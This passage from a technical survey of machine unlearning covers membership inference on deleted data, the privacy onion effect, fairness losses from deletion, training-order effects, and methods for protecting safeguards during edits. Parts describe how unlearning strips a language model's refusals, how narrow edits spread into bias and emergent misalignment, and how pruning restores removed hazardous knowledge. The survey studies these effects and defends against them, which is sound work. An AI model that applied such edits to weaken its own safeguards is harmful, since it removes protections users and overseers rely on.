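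Chen and colleagues tested several defenses on a logistic regression model, against which the attack had an AUC of about 0.97 with no defense. Publishing only the model's highest probability barely lowered the AUC, to about 0.95. Publishing only the predicted category lowered it to 0.55 or less, although the team warns that later attacks can partly reconstruct the probabilities from the category. When both versions of the model were trained with differential privacy, the attack did roughly no better than guessing. *Game-Theoretic Machine Unlearning* (2024) confirms that this defense works but lowers the model's performance. SISA also weakened the attack, probably because averaging several models' predictions dilutes the effect of any one record.

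The same comparison can expose people who never asked for deletion. Chen and colleagues found only a small effect on the remaining records, with an AUC below 0.6 for every model they tested. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) uses an attack designed specifically for those records and reports that access to both versions of the model significantly increases the leakage. Its experiments cover only image classifiers, and it leaves language to future work.

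### The privacy onion effect

Deleting some records may make other people's records easier to detect, even for an attacker who sees only the new model. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) removed the records most vulnerable to membership inference and found that some previously safe ones became vulnerable. They compare this to peeling off one layer of an onion and exposing the next.

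The team used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. They trained 200,000 models, each on a random half of the images, so that for every image they had many models that had seen it and many that had not. Let $g$ be the gap between a model's highest and second-highest scores for an image. The attack fits one normal distribution to $g$ for the models that trained on the image and another for the rest, then computes

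$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(g;\, \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(g;\, \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}.$$

If $\Lambda$ is above 1, the model under attack probably trained on the image. An attacker who wants fewer false alarms can set a higher threshold. Carlini and colleagues set theirs so that the attack wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 images that were not in the training data.

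At that threshold, the attack correctly identified 1.5 percent of the training images. The team then ranked all the images by how easy they were to attack. Among the 45,000 safest, the attack identified only 0.1 percent. When the team removed the other 5,000 images and trained new models on the rest, the attack identified 0.6 percent of the same 45,000. The removal lowered the overall rate but made the remaining images six times as likely to be identified.

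The team ruled out several simpler explanations. Two independent sets of 100,000 models gave nearly identical rankings, so noise could not account for the result. The smaller dataset could not explain it either, because removing 5,000 random images made almost no difference. The team also tested whether the model had used the freed capacity to memorize other images. If so, filling that capacity again should have protected the remaining images, but replacing the removed images with 5,000 unrelated, randomly labeled ones made very little difference to how exposed the remaining images were.

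The best explanation is that similar unusual records make each other harder to detect. Suppose two people on the forum describe the same rare illness in similar words. A model that has learned from the first post will perform well on the second whether or not it trained on it, so it is hard to tell if the second was in the training data. Once the first post is removed, training on the second visibly improves the model's performance on it, which makes the second post easier to detect.

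Carlini and colleagues tested this on ten images that had become much more exposed. The attack was right about them 71 percent of the time on average before any removal and 90 percent afterwards. Removing just 25 influential neighbors of each image raised the figure to 82 percent. For ten randomly chosen images, the same procedure raised it only from 67 to 71 percent, so the effect is mostly on records that were already somewhat unusual.

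This suggests that someone could deliberately expose a chosen person by requesting the deletion of certain records. The attacker would need to know which records protect the target and have some right to delete them, which seems difficult in practice. Accidental harm is more plausible, because people who know their data is exposed may be the most likely to request deletion. Judging by the experiment with random images, random requests should do little harm.

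The effect also makes a common test of unlearning less reliable. The survey *Unlearning Imperative* (Kang, Bui and colleagues, 2025) describes membership inference as a standard way to check whether a language model has forgotten something. Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on it, because a record that the attack misses today may become detectable after other people's records are deleted. A company might conclude that a record doesn't need unlearning, and the next round of deletion requests could then expose it.

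### When one group requests more deletions

Deletion can also make a model less accurate for a group whose members request it more often. Here is an invented example. A bank predicts whether applicants will repay a loan, using only whether their income is regular or irregular. For each kind of income, the model predicts the more common outcome in its training data, which has 1,000 records:

- The majority group has 900 people. The 860 with regular incomes repaid, and the 40 with irregular incomes did not.
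- The minority group has 100 people, many of them seasonal workers. All of them repaid, 40 with regular incomes and 60 with irregular ones.

Among people with irregular incomes, 60 repaid and 40 did not, so the model predicts repayment. Then 30 of the seasonal workers have their records deleted, and the bank retrains the model. The count is now 30 to 40, and the model predicts default for anyone with an irregular income. On 1,000 new applicants with the same makeup as the original data, its accuracy changes as follows:

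| Applicants | Before the deletions | After the deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 95.6% | 100% |
| Minority | 100% | 40% |
| Everyone | 96.0% | 94.0% |

A developer who checked only overall accuracy would see a drop of two points. The retraining was exact, so the deletion worked correctly. If the 30 requests had come evenly from all 1,000 people, about 58 repayments and 39 defaults would have remained among those with irregular incomes, and the prediction would not have changed. A real model uses more information and usually changes more gradually, but *Group-Robust Machine Unlearning* reports the same kind of loss in experiments where most of the deleted data came from one group.

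Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair*, found much weaker effects. They compared full retraining, SISA and AmnesiacML on small neural networks trained on census, bank marketing and criminal records. AmnesiacML saves the change that each batch of training data makes to the weights. To delete records, it subtracts the changes made by the batches that contained them.

Deleting a random 1 to 20 percent of the data had no clear effect on fairness. When the researchers then removed half of one group's records, full retraining still changed fairness only slightly, and AmnesiacML's results were usually close to those of retraining. SISA did better when the researchers put records that were likely to be deleted into the same shards. In nine of ten tests, this version came closest to giving both groups favorable predictions at the same rate.

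These results do not contradict the invented example, where a few dozen records decided the outcome. Two of the three datasets had more than 45,000 records, so a group that lost half its members may still have had thousands left. Equal rates of favorable predictions don't guarantee equal accuracy, although the team also compared error rates. The risk is probably greatest for groups that had few records before any deletion.

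### Language models trained in shards

In *FairSISA*, Kadhe, Halimi and colleagues (2023) studied this question in language models. They cite Zhang and colleagues as showing that unlearning can increase disparity, a stronger claim than that study's overall results support. They used BERT, GPT2 and DistilGPT2, which are small by current standards, to classify posts as toxic or not. The data came from HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab. They grouped the posts by whether they mentioned religion, and separately by whether they mentioned race.

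Their measure was equalized odds. Let $\hat Y = 1$ mean that the model calls a post toxic, let $Y$ be the correct label, and let $A$ show whether the post mentions the topic. Equalized odds requires

$$\Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = \Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid A=1, Y=y) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1.$$

The model must catch the same share of toxic posts in both groups and wrongly flag the same share of harmless ones. A model that flags harmless posts more often because they mention Islam or Judaism fails this test.

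The team split the data into 3, 5 or 7 shards and compared the results with those of a single model, averaging over five runs. Accuracy generally fell as the number of shards rose. Fairness showed no steady trend, but it could get worse in all three models. For instance, BERT with three shards was consistently less fair on religion than the single model.

The loss occurred before anyone had requested a deletion, because preparing for deletions left each model in the ensemble with fewer examples of every group. In a test where only one shard had a balanced sample, the gap between groups was much larger than with random shards. Kadhe and colleagues point out that putting records likely to be deleted into designated shards could create this kind of imbalance, yet that arrangement worked well for Zhang and colleagues. The two teams used different data, models and measures, so a developer who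 wants to save computation this way would have to test the effect on fairness directly.

Qiu and colleagues include FairSISA in their survey of language model unlearning, but FairSISA tests classification rather than the open-ended answers a chatbot writes. ConflictEval is closer to chatbot use, and its privacy edits often weakened earlier debiasing. But the authors whose information was deleted did not come mainly from one group, so ConflictEval cannot show what happens when most deletion requests come from one group. *Fairness Implications of Machine Unlearning* reports that some methods for removing sexual content from image generators amplify existing biases, so the problem isn't limited to deleting personal data.

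### Correcting the predictions

Kadhe and colleagues proposed correcting the ensemble's output without changing the models. When the ensemble labels a post toxic, for example, the system keeps that label with a probability set separately for each group and otherwise changes it. An optimization procedure chooses the probabilities that cause the fewest errors while satisfying equalized odds.

The correction can be applied to the result of the models' vote or to each model's prediction before the vote. A third version sets a probability for every possible pattern of votes in each group, which requires $2^{S+1}$ probabilities for $S$ shards, or 256 for seven. The team proved that this third version is the most accurate one that satisfies equalized odds. It was generally the most accurate in the experiments, but correcting each model before the vote usually gave the best balance of accuracy and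 fairness.

All three versions require knowing which group an input belongs to. They also cannot supply information that a model lacks, so they may equalize error rates partly by adding errors for the group that the model served better. They can only adjust yes-or-no predictions, so they cannot be applied to a chatbot's answer about someone's career.

### Keeping fairness in the training objective

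Oesterling, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Machine Unlearning*, build fairness into the model before any deletion. Write $s_i$ for the model's score for person $i$, and let the two groups have $n_a$ and $n_b$ members. Let $P$ be the set of all pairs $(i,j)$ in which $i$ belongs to the first group, $j$ belongs to the second, and both had the same outcome. To the ordinary training loss, the method adds

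$$\frac{\gamma}{(n_a n_b)^2} \Big( \sum_{(i,j) \in P} (s_i - s_j) \Big)^2.$$

The penalty term grows when one group's scores are systematically lower, and the constant $\gamma$ sets its strength. In the loan example, the retrained model would give seasonal workers who repaid lower scores than majority applicants who repaid, and the penalty would push those scores back up.

The difficulty is that one person's record appears in many comparisons. Earlier methods could subtract a record's own contribution to the loss, but here they would leave its effect on all those comparisons in place. Oesterling and colleagues calculate a correction $\Delta$ that includes both, and update the weights in one step:

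$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + H^{-1}\Delta.$$

$H$ is a matrix that describes how the loss on the remaining data curves around the current weights. The method also adds random noise during training, so nobody can reliably tell the edited model from one retrained without the record. For any set of possible models, editing and retraining produce a model in that set with probabilities that differ by at most a factor of $e^\epsilon$ plus a small constant $\delta$. This limits how much incomplete deletion could reveal, but the noise and the fairness penalty both reduce accuracy.

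The team reports results close to those of fair retraining, whether the deleted records were chosen at random, from the minority or from the majority. But the guarantee requires a convex loss, which has no separate low points where training could settle. Logistic regression meets this requirement, unlike language models. For a model with 8 billion weights, the matrix would also be too large to handle, with 64 quintillion entries.

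### Adjusting the weight of each record

Deletion can also improve fairness if the developer chooses which records to delete. *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* removes biased samples or features from image models. In a smile-detection task, it reports an improvement of up to 97.37 percent in demographic parity, which compares how often a model gives each group a positive prediction. People who file deletion requests do not choose records to improve fairness, so this result does not show the usual effect of a request.

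Qiao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning*, argue that removing records entirely is too crude for debiasing. On census data, they estimated how leaving out each record individually would change the model's fairness and predictive performance. The two changes were almost uncorrelated, and about half of the records made the model at least slightly less fair. Deleting the worst 20 percent would leave many of these records in place and lose useful information from the deleted ones.

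Their alternative gives each record $j$ an adjustment $\epsilon_j$. A value of −1 removes the record, 0 leaves it unchanged, and a positive value increases its influence. Let $F_j$ be the estimated change in unfairness from removing record $j$, and $U_j$ the estimated change in prediction error. The method chooses the adjustments that minimize

$$-\sum_j \epsilon_j F_j + \lambda \sum_j \epsilon_j^2,$$

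subject to two limits. The estimated reduction in unfairness may not exceed the unfairness present at the start, which guards against reversing the bias, and the estimated prediction error, $-\sum_j \epsilon_j U_j$, may not rise. The second term keeps the adjustments small, because the estimates are less reliable for large changes.

Qiao and colleagues report better fairness and less performance loss than with complete removal. Their estimates depend on the same kind of matrix as Oesterling's update. For large models, Qiao and colleagues suggest replacing the matrix with a constant and taking ordinary training steps. The weights could then guide methods such as gradient ascent, which developers already use on language models.

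The man with the forum post wants his address gone, so giving the post a smaller weight would not satisfy him. Qiao and colleagues accept that complete removal suits privacy requests. A developer could delete his post completely and adjust the weights of the remaining records to offset any loss of fairness, but this second edit could have side effects on the model's refusals.

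## Unlearning in models trained in stages

Developers train a language model in stages. After pretraining, they may teach it to follow instructions, add specialist knowledge and then safety-tune it. A deletion request arrives after all these stages, and the engineers who handle it may not know the order of the stages, particularly if another company trained the model. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that this order can change what a deletion does.

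### Retrain equivalence

The team judges a deletion by retrain equivalence, which means that the edited model makes the same predictions as a model retrained from scratch on the retain set. Let $\theta_u$ be the edited model and $\theta_r$ the retrained one. The distance between them is the average squared difference between their predictions on $m$ test inputs:

$$d(\theta_u,\theta_r) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|\text{Pred}(\theta_u,x_i)-\text{Pred}(\theta_r,x_i)\big\|^2.$$

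The edited model meets the standard if this distance is no larger than a small tolerance $\varepsilon$.

The standard covers safeguards as well as the deleted data. If the company retrained its model without the man's forum post and then repeated the safety tuning, the new model should refuse harmful requests about as often as the old one, because one unrelated post would hardly affect refusals. A deletion that makes the model more likely to write malware therefore fails the standard, even if it removes the man's address.

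Yu and colleagues study local unlearning, which updates the weights using only gradients computed on the forget set. Gradient ascent and NPO are both local in their basic form. The compute they need does not grow with the size of the retain set, which matters when that set has trillions of tokens. A method that adds a retain-set term is not local, so Yu and colleagues' argument does not cover it.

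### One weight and two training stages

The simplest case is a model with a single weight $\theta$, whose prediction is $\theta$ itself. The weight starts at 0. Each training stage has one target $y$ and picks the weight that minimizes

$$(\theta - y)^2 + (\theta - \theta_{\text{prev}})^2,$$

where the second term keeps the weight near its value from the previous stage. The best choice is halfway between the target and the previous weight. Let stage A have the target 4 and stage B the target 12. Training on A and then B takes the weight from 0 to 2 and then to 7. Training on B and then A takes it from 0 to 6 and then to 5.

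Now the developer has to delete stage A. Retraining on B alone gives a weight of 6, whatever the original order was. Gradient ascent on A's data instead pushes the weight away from 4. With step size $\eta$, each step multiplies the distance from 4 by $1+2\eta$. If $\eta$ is 0.05, the distance grows by 10 percent per step:

| Steps of gradient ascent | Trained on A, then B | Trained on B, then A | Retrained on B alone |
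|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.00 | 5.00 | 6 |
| 7 | 9.85 | 5.95 | 6 |
| 20 | 24.18 | 10.73 | 6 |

The model that started training on B comes close to the right answer after seven steps. The other model had already passed the right answer before the deletion began, so every step moves it further away. No number of steps works for both models, and a developer who knows neither the training order nor the retrained result cannot tell when to stop.

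Yu and colleagues prove a general version for linear models with many weights. Let $\Delta_0$ be the difference between the two models' weights before the deletion, $X_U$ the forget-set inputs and $k$ their number. When one model's update is subtracted from the other's, the forget-set answers cancel out, which leaves

$$\Delta_t = \Big(I + \frac{2\eta}{k} X_U^\top X_U\Big)^{t} \Delta_0$$

after $t$ steps. The part of the difference that affects predictions on the forget set therefore grows exponentially. Once the two models are far enough apart, they cannot both be close to the same retrained model.

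The weakness of this proof is that gradient ascent on a squared loss diverges whatever the training history, and developers know to stop it early. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) gives an argument that does not depend on gradient ascent. For example, a learner that sets its threshold at the smallest positive example it has seen returns 3 for a dataset with positive examples at 3 and 5, and also for one with positive examples at 3 and 9. If someone deletes the 3, retraining gives 5 in the first case and 9 in the second. A method that receives only the model and the deleted example receives the same information in both cases, so it cannot get both right.

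The remedy is to keep more information. Radić and colleagues show that, for this kind of learner, a model that can handle any deletion of up to $m$ examples must retain roughly $m$ times as much information about its training data as an ordinarily trained model does. If the model doesn't retain that much, the developer must keep the data itself or some record of the training, such as SISA's checkpoints.

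### Four training orders in language models

Because language models are not linear, Yu and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained five base models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, in four stages: instruction following, facts about TOFU's invented authors, school mathematics and safety tuning. Safety tuning came first, second, third or last, and the other three stages always kept that order. The team then tried to unlearn the safety tuning with gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO, a variant of NPO without the frozen copy.

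Retraining without safety tuning would leave the same three stages in the same order, so unlearning has the same target for all four versions of a model, apart from random variation. If the versions behave differently after unlearning, at most one of them can match that target. The table gives results for NPO. The fall in refusals is the drop in the average log probability of 21 refusal phrases, and the shift in author answers is the change in the average log probability of correct answers about the authors.

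| Position of safety tuning | Llama-3.1-8B: fall in refusals | Llama-3.1-8B: shift in author answers | Qwen2.5-14B: fall in refusals | Qwen2.5-14B: change in mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.18 | 0.55 | 0.12 | +3.4 points |
| Second | 2.21 | 0.55 | 1.02 | −4.6 points |
| Third | 3.45 | 0.78 | 2.31 | −23.5 points |
| Last | 0.68 | 0.07 | −0.86 | +3.5 points |

Unlearning with the same method and data lowered one version of Qwen's accuracy on a mathematics test by almost 25 percentage points but did not harm another version. When safety tuning was the last stage of training, trying to unlearn refusals made Qwen more likely to refuse.

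The last row shows what Yu and colleagues call the recency effect, in which unlearning is slowest when it directly follows the training stage it is meant to remove. They report one exception among the 15 combinations of model and method, but their results contain two, both with SimNPO on Qwen models. Slower unlearning often did less damage to other abilities. At a higher learning rate, however, the version of Qwen2.5-1.5B that had learned refusals last was the slowest to forget them and also had the largest loss in other abilities.

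Testing the models before unlearning would not have revealed these differences. For two of the Llama models, versions that made nearly identical predictions beforehand diverged once unlearning began.

Most of the results come from single runs, because taking one of the largest models through all four stages took a day on four high-end processors. The team repeated the experiment with four random seeds on only one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. In those runs, the training orders differed clearly in the first few steps, but the runs became less consistent as unlearning went on. The evidence that training order matters is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular figure in the table.

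Training order also affected how thoroughly a model forgot. The team taught Llama-3.2-3B three responses to each of 40 harmful requests: a refusal and two differently worded openings of a compliant answer. They then used gradient ascent to unlearn one of the compliant wordings. Of the six possible training orders, the other compliant wording also became less likely only in the two where the model had learned the targeted wording first. The team ran each order only once, so this could be a coincidence. Still, a developer who checked only the wording in the forget set would have judged the unlearning successful in all six.

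### When safety tuning is one of the stages

The team unlearned refusals on purpose, so these experiments cannot show how often deleting personal data weakens refusals. They do suggest that two companies could train on the same data, delete the same record with the same method and end up with models that refuse different requests, which makes it harder for one company to rely on the other's tests. A company would also have to repeat its own tests if it moved safety tuning to another point in training.

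Safety tuning usually comes late in training, and because of the recency effect, the refusals it teaches seem hard to remove when unlearning targets them directly. This doesn't show that they are safe when unlearning targets something else. The man's address entered the model in pretraining, long before the safety tuning. In these experiments, older material was usually quicker to unlearn, and quick unlearning often did more damage to other behavior. We can only guess whether unlearning his address would damage the refusals.

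Yu and colleagues conclude that no unlearning method can be local, work without knowledge of the training order, and guarantee retrain equivalence all at once. A method that gives up locality uses retained data, which could include refusals.

### Reducing refusals in one domain

A company may want its model to refuse less in one domain. A security firm, for example, might want it to answer questions about attacks that a general chatbot would decline. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna et al., 2025) tests whether the effects of such a change stay within that domain. It uses an unlearning method based on NPO to make chat versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B less likely to refuse requests about either cybersecurity or physical safety.

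The team measured refusals in seven domains before and after the edit, using another language model as the judge. For bias and toxicity, the score is the share of answers the judge did not label biased or toxic.

The cybersecurity edit cut refusals in its own domain from 67 to 6 percent on Mistral and from 93 to 10 percent on Qwen, with limited side effects. Refusals of requests about physical safety fell from 94 to 64 percent on Mistral, but only from 98 to 91 percent on Qwen. Bias scores fell by 2 points on Mistral and 5.5 on Qwen.

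The physical safety edit spread much further. The table also includes a second version of this edit, in which the team trained on retained data at the same time:

| Domain | Mistral: before | Edit alone | With retained data | Qwen: before | Edit alone | With retained data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical safety (target) | 94.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 | 98.0 | 18.3 | 16.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 | 93.0 | 13.0 | 55.0 |
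| Bias | 96.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 | 100.0 | 62.0 | 70.0 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 96.5 | 94.0 | 100.0 | 71.0 | 83.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 16.7 | 26.0 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 37.5 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 9.5 | 18.0 | 32.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 35.0 | 7.0 | 12.3 |

On Mistral, refusals fell almost as far in cybersecurity as in the target domain. The damage to bias scores is more surprising, because the edit had nothing to do with religious or other social groups. In one test, a user mentions a Buddhist friend and a Muslim friend and asks which is a religious extremist, without giving any information that points to either. The original Qwen model declined to label either friend, but after the edit it suggested the Muslim friend.

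Mushtaq and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, a term from earlier research in which training a model to write insecure code made it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Most of what they measured is milder, because a model that answers more harmful requests has become more compliant but has not necessarily developed harmful tendencies of its own. The edited Qwen model also refused only 10.5 percent of harmless questions, down from 51.5 percent before editing. As in CrossRiskEval's controlled experiment, much of the change may have been a drop in the model's general tendency to refuse.

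The loss of refusals barely showed in tests of general ability. The physical safety edit lowered the MMLU score by 1.1 points on Mistral and 0.2 on Qwen, partly because the team used MMLU questions to decide when to stop training. A developer could follow the same sensible rule and release a model that had lost most of its refusals in a domain the developer never meant to change.

Refusals can also be difficult to count. After a lighter version of the edit, Qwen still refused requests about physical safety, but it began doing so in computer code, in one case by writing a function that returned "False". The Qwen figures for this domain therefore come from a heavier edit than the Mistral figures do.

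### How much retained data restored

In the second version of the edit, the retained data consisted of refusals from the other domains and answers to harmless requests. Mushtaq and colleagues conclude that this can largely, if not fully, restore the affected domains. That is true of cybersecurity and sensitive content on Mistral, where refusals ended above their original levels. Elsewhere the recovery was partial at best. Mistral regained about 30 percent of its lost bias score and 46 percent of its lost refusals of privacy requests, while Qwen regained 21 percent of the bias score and none of the refusals. These are the best results from three ratios of retained data to forget data, so an attempt that doesn't tune the ratio might do worse.

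The conclusion better fits the results of the team's comparison method, which used ordinary fine-tuning to reduce refusals. With retained data added, that method brought Mistral's bias score back to 96.0 and Qwen's to 85.0, but Qwen's MMLU score was then 63.0, compared with 71.7 for the original model.

Retained data also helps only if the developer knows which domains need it. The team looked for a way to predict this from the unedited model. They computed a typical direction in the layer 5 activations for each of the two target domains and measured how closely prompts from other domains aligned with it. On Mistral, the cybersecurity direction overlapped mainly with physical safety, the physical safety direction overlapped with every other domain, and the side effects followed the same pattern.

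This comparison is possible before any edit, unlike ConflictEval's measurement of opposing shifts. But the evidence here is a correlation across two edits on small models, which is too little to justify leaving a domain out of the retained data or the tests.

### Combining unlearning with compression and factual edits

Companies also change released models for reasons unrelated to safeguards. They compress models to make them cheaper to run, either by pruning, which sets some weights to zero, or by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. They may also use knowledge editing to correct outdated facts. Qiu and colleagues point out that knowledge editing specifies a new answer, whereas unlearning removes the old one without necessarily replacing it.

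In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) tested 417 combinations of three knowledge-editing methods, four compression methods and three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama-3-8B. The unlearning aimed to remove hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity. They measured this with four-option multiple-choice questions, on which a model that had forgotten everything would score about 0.25 by guessing. The original model scored 0.58.

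The team defined two measures of how well a pair of changes works together. Let $s_{\text{first}}$ be the score for one change when it comes first and $s_{\text{second}}$ the score for the same change when it comes second, on a scale where 1 is best. For fixed settings, the measures are

$$\text{order-free error} = 1 - \max(s_{\text{first}}, s_{\text{second}}), \qquad \text{order sensitivity} = |s_{\text{first}} - s_{\text{second}}|.$$

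Order-free error is the error that remains when a developer applies two methods in the better order, and order sensitivity is the difference between the two orders' scores. (The printed formula for order-free error uses the smaller score, but the team's description and results use the larger.) For example, when the team edited a model with MEMIT, a knowledge-editing method, and then pruned it, the model gave the corrected answer in 70 percent of cases. When they pruned it first, the figure was 95 percent. The order-free error is therefore 0.05 and the order sensitivity about 0.25.

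The next table shows how much the better order depends on the methods. It covers 25 percent pruning with Wanda and 4-bit quantization with GPTQ. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on retained text.

| Change | Compression | Score if compression comes last | Score if compression comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual edits with MEMIT | Wanda | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Factual edits with fine-tuning | GPTQ | 0.79 | 0.44 |
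| Unlearning with RMU | Wanda | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Unlearning with RMU | GPTQ | 0.27 | about 0.45 |
| Unlearning with gradient difference | Wanda | 0.35 | about 0.52 |

A high score is good for factual edits but bad for unlearning. When RMU was applied to a model already compressed with GPTQ, it removed less than half of the hazardous knowledge. A company could face the same difficulty if it quantizes its model for release and then receives a request to remove something.

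Compression can also bring back knowledge that unlearning had removed. Gradient difference alone lowered the hazardous-knowledge score to 0.26. Pruning 45 percent of the weights with Wanda then raised the score to 0.46, close to the 0.50 of a model with the same pruning and no unlearning. With RMU, the score was 0.29 both before and after the same pruning. Pruning isn't meant to affect safety, so a developer might not think to repeat the safety tests after it.

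Order barely mattered for some combinations of methods. RMU and MEMIT had an order sensitivity of 0.01 on both the factual edits and the hazardous knowledge. This was still true when both methods changed the same layers, so two edits can share layers without conflicting.

RMU and gradient difference both used retained text from Wikipedia in training, yet gradient difference was highly sensitive to order when combined with factual edits. When the edits were made by fine-tuning, they succeeded about 99 percent of the time in one order and 32 percent in the other. Yu's proof doesn't cover methods that use retained data, but their results can still depend on order.

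MEMIT's most striking order effect did not carry over to other models. Its order sensitivity with Wanda was 0.24 on Llama-3-8B, but 0.00 on Mistral-7B and 0.01 on Yi-1.5-9B. Even on the chat version of Llama-3-8B, it was only about 0.05.

Kolbeinsson and colleagues also applied Wanda, MEMIT and RMU in all six orders. They recommend compressing first, then unlearning, and making factual edits last, but their results only modestly support this order. On both versions of Llama-3-8B, the two sequences that began with compression left more hazardous knowledge in the model than the other four. On the chat version, the order with the most successful factual edits (99.1 percent) was the worst for unlearning, and the best order for unlearning had the fewest successful edits (74.8 percent), so a developer would have to decide which mattered more.

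### No test of deleting personal data

*Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", distinguishes deleting particular training data from changing behavior to fit a policy. The standard for a deletion is a model retrained without the data, whereas a policy change succeeds if the model does what the policy requires. The edits by Mushtaq and colleagues are policy changes. Kolbeinsson and colleagues removed knowledge of a subject and measured how much of it remained, but did not test how closely the result matched a retrained model. Yu and colleagues tried to delete a defined set of training data, but that data consisted of refusals, and the facts about invented authors were part of what the model was supposed to keep.

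None of the three teams deleted personal data, and privacy appears only as a kind of request that Mushtaq's models should refuse. ConflictEval is still the closest test of the man's case.

In all three studies, a method's success at its own task did not determine what happened to the rest of the model. Order changed the results for every model Yu's team tested but hardly affected RMU and MEMIT, so any effect on a privacy deletion could depend heavily on the method.

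Researchers could test this directly with little new material. They could take Yu's four training orders, delete some of the invented authors instead of the refusals, and count harmful answers before and after. They could then compress the edited models and check both the refusals and the deleted facts again. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) finds that there is not yet enough evidence to show that a removal survives later updates.

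## Training methods that protect earlier safeguards during an edit

A company that wants to delete the man's address without weakening its model's refusals can change how it makes the edit, repair the refusals afterwards, or train the model beforehand so that its refusals are harder to undo. All three methods require the company to know which safeguard it wants to protect.

### Adding safety examples to the training data

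The simplest method is to mix harmful requests and suitable refusals into the data used for the deletion. The developer then minimizes $\mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}} + \mu \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$, where $\mu$ sets how much the refusals count. Write $g_e$ and $g_s$ for the gradients of the deletion loss and the safety loss. A small training step of size $\eta$ changes the two losses by approximately

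$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}} \approx -\eta\,\big(g_s \cdot g_e + \mu \|g_s\|^2\big), \qquad \Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}} \approx -\eta\,\big(\|g_e\|^2 + \mu\, g_s \cdot g_e\big).$$

Suppose the gradients partly oppose each other, with $g_s \cdot g_e = -2$, $\|g_s\|^2 = 4$ and $\|g_e\|^2 = 9$. Without safety examples, each step raises the safety loss by $2\eta$. Adding them with $\mu = 0.5$ keeps the safety loss constant, but each step lowers the deletion loss by $8\eta$ instead of $9\eta$. A larger $\mu$ would strengthen the refusals and slow the deletion further.

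The calculation applies only to the kinds of refusal in the sample. Examples about malware may do little to preserve refusals of fraud requests, and nothing to preserve safeguards against bias. When Mushtaq and colleagues added retained refusals to their physical safety edit, Mistral recovered its cybersecurity refusals but less than a third of its lost bias score.

This method is the obvious baseline for more complicated ones because it needs no earlier checkpoint or access to activations, and its main drawback is the extra computation for each added example. If another company did the safety tuning and did not share the data, the developer can create new examples by collecting the unedited model's refusals.

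### Penalizing shifts that undo the first edit

In ConflictEval, a second edit weakened an earlier safeguard when it moved the model's activations in the opposite direction from the first edit. Meng and colleagues used this observation to design Conflict-Triggered Directional Retention (CTDR), a training method that adds a penalty to the second edit's loss for moving the activations back.

The developer first chooses a fixed set of examples of the earlier risk, called anchors. For each anchor $x$ and layer $\ell$, they store how far the first edit moved the activation along the risk direction $v_\ell$:

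$$a_\ell(x) = v_\ell^\top\big[h_\ell(M_1,x) - h_\ell(M_0,x)\big].$$

As before, $M_0$ is the starting model and $M_1$ the model after the first edit. During the second edit, the developer measures how far the current model $M_\theta$ has moved from $M_1$ along the same direction:

$$b_\ell(x;\theta) = v_\ell^\top\big[h_\ell(M_\theta,x) - h_\ell(M_1,x)\big].$$

If $a_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ have opposite signs, the second edit is undoing the first. For a small batch $B$ of anchors, the penalty in layer $\ell$ is

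$$P_\ell(\theta) = \frac{\sum_{x \in B} \max\big(0,\, -a_\ell(x)\, b_\ell(x;\theta)\big)^2}{\epsilon + \sum_{x \in B} a_\ell(x)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The developer trains the model to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{second}} + \lambda \sum_{\ell} w_\ell P_\ell(\theta).$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{second}}$ is the second edit's ordinary loss, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $w_\ell$ is the weight given to layer $\ell$. The sum covers only the layers where the first edit's shift supported the protection.

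Suppose DPO moved one anchor three units away from the harmful side, so $a = -3$. If NPO then moves it two units back, $b = 2$ and the fraction is $6^2/3^2 = 4$. If NPO instead moves it one unit further away, the fraction is 0. With several anchors, the fraction is a weighted average of the squared backward shifts, with weights proportional to $a^2$. An anchor that DPO moved three units therefore counts nine times as much as one it moved one unit. Training starts from $M_1$, where every $b$ is 0, so the penalty has no effect until the second edit begins to undo the first.

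The layer weights $w_\ell$ come from the earlier test in which the researchers cancelled the first edit's shift in one layer at a time. If cancelling the shift in one layer raises the risk proxy by 0.3 and cancelling it in another raises the proxy by 0.1, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

The team tested CTDR on six conflicts, with $\lambda = 1$ throughout. In the table, the earlier risk is measured by the attack success rate in the first four rows, extraction strength in the fifth and the fairness score in the last. The scores with CTDR are calculated from the reported RRR values.

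| Edits and model | RRR without CTDR | RRR with CTDR | Earlier risk after the first edit | After an ordinary second edit | After a second edit with CTDR | Later gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, then RMU (Llama-3.2-1B) | 0.310 | −0.053 | 0.467 | 0.525 | 0.457 | 99.5% |
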